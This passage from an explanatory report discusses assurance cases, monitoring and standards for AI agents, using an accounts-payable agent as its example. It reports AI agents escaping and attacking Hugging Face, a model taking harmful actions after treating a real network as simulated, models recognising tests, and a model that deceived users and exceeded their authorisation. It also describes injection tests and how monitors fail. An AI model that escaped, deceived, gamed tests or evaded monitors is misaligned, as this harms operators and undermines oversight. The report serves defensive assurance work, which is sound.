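A reviewer should also check whether the company could lose the money even if all five supporting claims are true. Here, a dishonest supplier whose account is properly in the file could plant text that makes the agent pay inflated invoices, and the hold wouldn't apply because no account changes. The supporting claims therefore don't establish the main claim, however good the evidence for them is. The company could narrow the main claim to payments to changed accounts and give inflated invoices their own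 entry, or it could add a supporting claim that code caps payments to each supplier at the value of its open purchase orders.

### OpenAI's proposal

AI developers have begun to adopt the idea for their own models. On 28 September 2026, after its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face and further escapes, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because AI systems become complex in new ways as their capabilities grow.

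The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes several of the guidelines, under which developers should store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise tests, and run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically. These guidelines mostly list measures, whereas a full safety case would also have to argue that the measures together make the remaining risk acceptable, and name the findings that would defeat that argument. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought that full implementation would be far better than current practice.

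In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI also now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release.

None of this covers the accounts-payable company's clerks or payment limits. The September guidelines apply only to training, and the earlier paper *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves out businesses that build products on other companies' models. The company can cite a provider's safety case as evidence about the model, but it has to write the rest of its own safety case itself.

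### Records from design to retirement

Most of the evidence for an assurance case is easiest to collect at the time of the work it describes.

| Stage | Records | Example in accounts payable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Data flows, likely attacks, list of tools and rights | A diagram traces supplier emails to the payment tool |
| Build | Origin and version of each component; who added each document to the index | Named contracts staff added every price clause |
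| Pre-release | Adaptive attack tests, fault tests and cost tests, including failed attempts | The payment service stops responding halfway through a payment |
| Release | Signed acceptance of residual risk, with an end date | The chief financial officer accepts AP-1 for one model version |
| Operation | Full logs, indicators, alerts and the response to each | A clerk pauses the agent after a rise in account changes |
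| Change | What changed, who approved it, which evidence expired and how to reverse it | The provider releases a new model version |
| Incident | Timeline, saved context, likely cause and new tests | Staff replay a wrong payment |
| Retirement | Proof that credentials no longer work and that staff have deleted the memory | The payment service refuses the agent's old key |

**Design and build.** A list of rights is useful only if it matches the live system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. The company could check rights the same way, with a nightly script that reports any the agent has that aren't on the list. The agencies also recommend asking suppliers for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. If researchers find a flaw in a software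 library, the company can use the bill to check whether its agent contains that library.

**Pre-release.** Automated tools can find many weaknesses with little human effort. Kumar and colleagues, at the security company Enkrypt AI, used a basic description of an agent to generate 120 scenarios for each of seven kinds of risk. A model scored the results, and its scores agreed well with people's for serious failures but less well for borderline ones. The researchers also replaced any scenario that drew no worrying response from a safe baseline agent, so the failure rates probably overstate how often ordinary work would go wrong, though they are useful for comparing designs.

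Tests should also include tasks that the agent can't finish without breaking its rules. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real. For accounts payable, a tester could remove a contract from the index and check whether the agent reports the missing contract or looks for it in places it shouldn't.

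The length of the test matters too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying a model built for long tasks encountered failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. If some invoices take three weeks of correspondence to settle, a test with one email and one reply provides little evidence of how the agent will handle them.

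**Release.** The agencies recommend giving an agent more autonomy in stages. The company might let the agent draft payments for a month, then pay up to $500, and later up to $10,000. Someone would have to sign off on each increase, based on evidence from the previous stage.

During operation, the logs should record the context, tool calls, results, model version and any block or approval. The agencies warn that tools may act outside what the monitoring system covers, which is another reason to compare the logs with the bank's records.

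An alert also needs a response deadline. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers.

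An hour could be too slow for accounts payable. The agent handles 400 emails in an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour, and 50 payments at the limit would total $500,000. If the company releases each day's payments in one evening batch, a clerk who pauses the agent at noon can still cancel that morning's payments.

In August, Anthropic discovered an incident that had happened in January. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had none left from January to search, so companies may want to keep logs longer than the law requires.

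An agent that nobody uses may still have a working key, a mailbox and a schedule that restarts it. When the company retires an agent, it should cancel all of these, then try the old key and save a record of the refusal as proof. It should also delete the agent's memory, including copies at the provider and, where possible, in backups. Importing the old memory into a new agent could also import a poisoned note. If investigators may need the memory, the company can archive it where no agent can search.

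### Indicators that can mislead

An indicator is useful if staff can count it regularly and know what a change might mean. For each of the four failures, some values that look reassuring may have a worrying cause.

| Failure | Indicator | Reassuring value | What may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | Detector alarms per 1,000 emails | None | The detector no longer receives the emails, or it misses new attacks |
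| Prompt injection | Share of planted test emails that change the agent's actions | 0% | The tests are old, or the model recognises them |
| Tool misuse | Blocked tool calls per 1,000 | None | The rule is off, or the agent has another route |
| Tool misuse | Payments that staff reverse | None | Nobody checks the payments |
| Retrieval poisoning | Invoice prices that differ from purchase orders | None | Buyers copy their prices from the poisoned index |
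| Retrieval poisoning | Share of passages with a recorded origin | 100% | The software enters "internal" when it doesn't know |
| Unbounded resource use | Runs that reach the spending cap | None | The cap is too high, or it leaves out some charges |
| Unbounded resource use | Average cost per email | Falling | The agent gives up on difficult invoices |

Cost per correctly finished invoice would be a better measure than cost per email, because giving up early doesn't improve it.

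Zero detections are especially hard to interpret. Suppose 20 malicious emails arrive at random times during the year, and a working detector catches 90% of them. It would catch an average of 1.5 a month, and none in about one month out of five. A single month without detections is therefore little evidence that the detector has failed or the attacks have stopped, but a whole year without any would be almost impossible unless one of those had happened.

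The company can get an answer sooner by sending itself test attacks. Each week, staff could send ten harmless injections to the ordinary mailbox from an outside address. If the detector flags nine of them, a month with no other alarms is more reassuring. Staff should vary the wording and remove the tests afterwards so that they don't enter the agent's memory.

Replaying a real incident is another good test of a detector. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. This test was easier because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it expanded the system. The system's response to a new breach in September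 is better evidence. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

A similar check by Anthropic showed that a monitor that relies on an agent's own explanation can repeat the agent's mistake. One monitor, which reads models' reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning, which wrongly treated the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

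People can also dismiss correct alarms. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed accurate warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. The company could have a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed alarms each month and record how many were real.

### When evidence expires

A change that reopens a register entry also makes some of the evidence behind it expire.

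| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that may remain valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Tests of attacks, errors and costs | Tests of limits in ordinary code |
| New tool | List of rights, worst possible loss, attack tests | Tests of limits on the old tools |
| New data source | Injection and poisoning tests | Practice phone calls |
| New permission | Worst possible loss and the signed acceptance | Tests of actions that don't involve the permission |
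| Newly published attack | Claims that the model or detector resists attacks | Limits that hold even if the attack works |

An assurance case that relies on code therefore needs less retesting. In the AP-1 case, the test of the supplier-file rule remains valid after a model update. Clerks should repeat the practice calls with messages from the new version, though, because a new model might write a more convincing false report that somebody has already phoned the supplier.

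Software can detect most of these changes. Each test result could list the model version, tools, permissions and data sources used in the test, and a nightly check could mark the result as expired when any of them differs from the live system. A person who follows the subject has to report newly published attacks. If evidence for an important claim expires, the company can go back to the previous model version or lower the payment limit until new tests are complete. Lowering the limit is the safer plan because the provider may have withdrawn the old version.

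Rerunning the old test set isn't enough. If the company gives its agent access to a shared calendar, the agent may again resist all 300 old attacks. But none of those attacks arrived in a calendar invitation, so the company has no evidence about attacks that do. Developers may also have adjusted the agent until it passed those tests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and cover only part of real conditions.

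The old tests are still worth running, because a new failure shows that something has become worse. A pass is much weaker evidence. The company also needs attacks that testers adapt to the new version, attacks through every new route, and tests based on recent incidents. OpenAI found that better results on tests built from its own incidents led to safer behaviour in real use. The company should also keep some tests from the developers so that they can't adjust the agent to pass them.

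### Models that recognise a test

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's behavioural tests were, because the model might have recognised the tests and behaved differently. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

The error can go in either direction, because a model that recognises a test might behave unusually well or might treat harmful actions as part of a game. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their results can't show how often they would do the same on a real network.

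OpenAI's proposal to set limits on how often models recognise tests is sensible, but recognition is hard to measure because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

The company can at least avoid obvious clues, such as an invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly $1,000. Testers could instead alter real past invoices and send them through the live mailbox while code holds any resulting payment. They could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar real invoices, since a large difference would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative. The model may still recognise a test, but the payment program will reject an account that isn't in the supplier file either way, which is another reason to base the main claim on code.

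### What independent testers add

Independent testers can question assumptions that the developers no longer notice, and they have less reason to want the launch to go ahead. They may also see evidence that the public can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this part of Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. For the sabotage report, METR also checked five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and agreed that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. When Anthropic revised that report, METR reviewed the new version too.

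Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. The agreement for that investigation gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These terms matter because a developer that chooses all the evidence can unintentionally leave out the worst of it.

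But outside testers don't automatically make a system safer. Irregular was also independent of Anthropic, and a misunderstanding between the two led to the misconfiguration. The contract should therefore name the person who verifies isolation and require a copy of their findings.

The accounts-payable company probably can't afford a long investigation. It could hire a security tester for a few days, provide the assurance case and a safe copy of the agent, and ask the tester to find one way the agent could lose the company more than $20,000. The tester should report to the chief financial officer, because the manager who runs the agent may have promised a launch date.

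### The paperwork objection

Critics object that such files become paperwork. The team that wants to launch an agent usually writes the case for it, so the team may include only favourable evidence. A thick file can then reassure managers who have never read it, which might be worse than having no file.

The length of periodic risk reports is a problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi complains about having to read another 186-page document every so often. He was sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have kept private. One careful reader's opinion is some evidence that the reports inform people, but it doesn't show that they reduce risk.

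Evidence has changed at least one major decision. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. The tests prompted that decision, and a company could run good tests without writing an elaborate file about them.

The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the file small. For each record, the company should name a decision that the record could change and the person who would make it, and should stop producing records that have neither. Somebody outside the launch team should write the defeaters. Software can collect most of the routine evidence without giving anyone more to read. For example, the nightly check of the agent's rights could save its result and email the owner only when it finds a difference.

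## What standards and laws ask organisations to show

Most standards and laws that apply to AI agents require an organisation to assess its risks, test the system and keep records. Few set a pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate, so an auditor can confirm that the accounts-payable company tested its agent but usually has no external threshold for judging the result.

### The EU AI Act

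The EU AI Act is the only binding law among the main instruments. Its most relevant duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring. The accounts-payable agent is probably exempt from these duties because paying suppliers isn't one of those uses, but an agent that scores job applicants' CVs would be covered.

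In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. According to the amending law, technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Systems in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. How long agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

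Four articles bear most directly on agents.

| Article | Requirement | Possible proof for a CV-scoring agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | Reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; judge the residual risk acceptable; test against thresholds set in advance | A dated risk file, the thresholds and the test results |
| 12, record-keeping | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically | The log of one applicant's assessment |
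| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it | Error rates and reports of attack tests |
| 72, monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | A monitoring plan and what it has found |

These duties fall on the "provider", which in the Act means whoever develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a hiring agent on somebody else's model is therefore the provider of that agent. Deployers have lighter duties, such as keeping the logs they control for at least six months.

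Article 9 comes closest to setting a pass mark. For example, the provider of the CV agent might decide before testing that hidden instructions may change at most 1 score in 200. An auditor can check that the provider recorded this limit before seeing the results. But the provider chooses the limit, and the Act requires only that it suit the system's purpose.

Article 15 is no more precise. It asks for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*). *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. The standard could still rise over time, because Article 8 requires compliance to take account of the generally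 acknowledged state of the art (text reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*). A provider that tests only against old, fixed attacks in 2028 could have trouble arguing that it meets this requirement.

For hiring and most other sensitive uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The amended law gives outside assessors a code for expertise in agentic AI, but only within a catch-all category for emerging technologies.

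*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions on whether the system's error rates are documented and whether robustness test reports are complete. A CV agent that obeyed half of all hidden instructions could pass both checks. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, isn't legally binding and is meant to help companies until European standards are ready.

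### ETSI's security baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is more specific about security. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it as EN 304 223 in December 2025, replacing TS 104 223, a specification from April of that year. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. Companies have to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires them to. Following it creates a legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act only if the EU lists it for that purpose in its Official Journal.

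The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, a company that runs an agent must test it before deployment, but the standard only recommends hiring independent testers. The company must also rerun evaluations on any released model it intends to use, which probably includes a new version of its current model.

ETSI's standard lets each company decide how much risk to accept and choose controls based on that decision and their cost. It also acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after controls are applied. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the companies that run the system, and they must tell their users. Under this rule, a model provider would have to warn nearly every customer about prompt injection.

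The accounts-payable company could use many of the same records for both texts. The last column applies only if the company later uses a similar agent for a high-risk purpose, such as hiring.

| Record | ETSI provision | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of the agent's tools and rights, checked against the live system | 5.1.2-6: only the permissions it needs | Article 9 |
| Prompt injection: adaptive attack tests and the test of the payment hold | 5.1.2-2 and 5.2.5-2: withstand attacks; test before deployment | Articles 9 and 15 |
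| Prompt injection: practice phone calls with clerks | 5.1.4-3: verify measures that rely on human oversight | Article 14, on human oversight |
| Tool misuse: logs of tool calls and blocked emails | 5.4.2-1: log system and user actions | Article 12 |
| Retrieval poisoning: who added each price clause | 5.1.2-3: audit trail for datasets | Article 15, general duty only |
| Unbounded resource use: proof that the spending cap stops a run | 5.1.2-2: withstand unexpected inputs and failures | Article 15, on faults |
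| Signed acceptance of residual risk | 5.1.3-1.3: controls in line with risk tolerance | Article 9 |
| Regular counts of account-change requests | 5.4.2-2: analyse logs for anomalies | Article 72 |
| Proof that the retired agent's data and settings are gone | 5.5.1-2: delete them securely | No direct equivalent in the four articles |

Both texts fit prompt injection and tool misuse better than retrieval poisoning and unbounded resource use. ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, and Article 15, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, uses the term in the same way. Neither definition therefore covers a false price in a contract index, although Article 15 imposes a general duty to resist outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs. Neither text names prompt injection in its requirements, but the Act's category of inputs designed to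 make a model err probably includes it.

Unbounded resource use gets the least attention of the four risks. Article 9 concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, so it hardly covers a company's own wasted money. An auditor who followed either text closely might never ask about spending, although a test of the spending cap is reasonable evidence that the agent can cope with faults.

ETSI (2026) argues that one-off audits are no longer sufficient for systems that change through updates and retraining. Its separate specification, TS 104 008, sets out a method for automated, continuous assessment. This method would suit the nightly check of the agent's rights, but judging whether last month's attack tests were demanding enough is harder to automate.

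### ISO and NIST

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to control its AI. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that accredited bodies can certify a company against the standard, but that it does not cover how an agent behaves.

The NIST documents are guidance. The AI Risk Management Framework organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The Cyber AI Profile covers the overlap between AI and cyber security.

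| Document | Status | Part most relevant to agents | What a company could show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023; voluntary | Risk criteria, assessment and treatment; event logs | A certificate for its management system |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Published 2023; guidance | Applies ISO's general risk process to AI | A risk assessment that follows the process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Published 2023; voluntary | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Its evaluations and decisions |
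| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Draft released in 2025; guidance | Cyber security of AI systems | A comparison of its practices with the draft |
| NIST control overlays | In development | Planned sets of controls for one agent and for several | Nothing specific to agents yet |
| NIST AI 800-4 | Report, not a set of requirements | Monitoring after deployment | A monitoring plan informed by it |

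An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can easily give a buyer false confidence. The standard requires a company to set criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and to apply them. If the accounts-payable agent followed planted text in half of its tests, the company might still get a certificate by recording the result, treating the risk and having a manager accept the remaining risk. A buyer could reasonably infer from the certificate that somebody had made a decision, but it would be weak evidence that the decision was sensible.

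The control overlays could eventually be the most useful of these documents. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of security controls tailored from a general baseline. The baseline comes from SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use. An auditor could therefore use an overlay for a single agent to see exactly which controls to look for.

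NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is far from finished. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026, but the overlays for single and multiple agents are still only proposed use cases. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order, so a contract that cites the overlays should give both names.

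### Government advice on agents

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in four other countries is not binding, but it gives the clearest advice on whether to use an agent at all. The agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

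The advice doesn't quantify "low-risk". The accounts-payable agent can read confidential contracts and pay $10,000 without approval, so on a strict reading it shouldn't be able to do either. The company could follow the advice by starting with an agent that only sorts invoices and drafts replies.

An organisation that follows the guidance could show an auditor these records:

- a rating of each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility
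- a list of approved tools and their versions
- credentials that expire when a job ends
- logs of human approval before high-impact actions
- a tested plan for detecting and containing a compromised agent

The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The controls for high-stakes actions also seem odd, because the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. They may expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

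They urge caution because current tests may miss critical problems, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Until tests and standards improve, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Like the five countries' guidance, the framework is voluntary and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it is more open to wider use of agents. It asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Suitable evidence would include limits on the agent's tools, a list of points at which a person must approve its actions, and test results from before deployment.

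### Who should set the pass mark

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework explicitly doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance. It makes sense to leave this to the deployer, because the same attack success rate can mean very different losses for different agents.

| Agent | Attack success rate | What a successful attack can do | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | Produce a misleading draft for a clerk to check | 5 bad drafts |
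| B | 0.5% | Send $10,000 | $5,000 lost |

A pass mark of 1% would reject agent A and approve agent B. It would also give companies little reason to add outside controls such as the payment hold, because these wouldn't improve their score.

Whether a model meets a fixed pass mark also depends on the attacks in the test. As CAISI's adaptive attacks showed, a model could pass one week and fail the next because somebody had written better attacks. A pass mark would also give developers a strong reason to train their models on the test.

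The main argument against letting deployers set their own tests and thresholds is that a company that wants to launch an agent has an incentive to choose a lenient threshold, and an auditor has no outside figure to challenge it with. The people harmed may also have had no say. For example, a job applicant who loses a place to someone who hid an instruction in his CV never agreed to the employer's risk tolerance. Small companies often can't run adaptive tests themselves, and if every company chooses its own test, buyers can't compare the results.

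Deployers may also ignore harm that spreads beyond them. Each company using a model might reasonably accept a small chance of paying a thief, but none has to account for the risk that one planted text works on all of them at once.

As a compromise, regulators could standardise the test and let deployers set most thresholds. They could require adaptive attacks, a minimum number of attempts, separate results for each harmful goal and a threshold set before testing. They could still set absolute limits for ordinary code where the right answer doesn't depend on how much risk a company will accept, such as a ban on payments to accounts outside the supplier file. The case for a public minimum is much stronger for uses that can seriously harm outsiders, such as hiring or medicine.

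Any pass mark would also need a rule on retests. If each attack independently has a 5% chance of succeeding, an agent has a 21% chance of resisting all 30 attacks in a test. A supplier that could take the test five times and report only the best result would have a 70% chance of reporting a perfect score.

### Certification and insurance

Some private schemes already test agents. The best known is AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. According to Zeltser, it has more than 50 controls in six areas, with annual audits and quarterly technical retests.

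Cloud Security Alliance describes how a company gets certified under AIUC-1. AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology, then tests the agent for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and other failures. A final audit determines whether the agent meets the standard. *Is Your AI Agent Ready for AIUC-1?*, by msaleme, a developer who sells readiness assessments, lists separate requirements for resisting adversarial input and restricting unsafe tool calls. Neither source gives a maximum attack success rate.

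This is more direct evidence for a buyer than an ISO certificate because somebody has attacked the agent itself. The tests seem most relevant to prompt injection and tool misuse, so a buyer should ask separately whether they also covered false documents in the agent's index and runaway spending.

AIUC's commercial interest is a serious weakness. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. It also accredits the auditors, who compete for repeat business from the customers who choose them. BSI is paid to carry out part of the audit, and its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* presents the result as credible, independent evidence.

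Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rate, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This gives them an incentive to test carefully that an ordinary auditor doesn't have. The incentive is weaker if the policy has low payout limits or exclusions, because these protect the insurer without making the agent any safer.

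AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Quarterly retests may be too infrequent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 about two months apart, so a customer who always used the latest version could easily be running a model that the last test didn't cover.

If the accounts-payable company buys a certified agent, it should ask for the report behind the certificate and the latest quarterly results. It should check that both cover the model version, email access and payment tool it plans to use. It should also ask how many attacks the testers tried and whether they adapted their attacks after failures. If the tested agent could only draft payments, the certificate provides almost no evidence about an agent that can send them.
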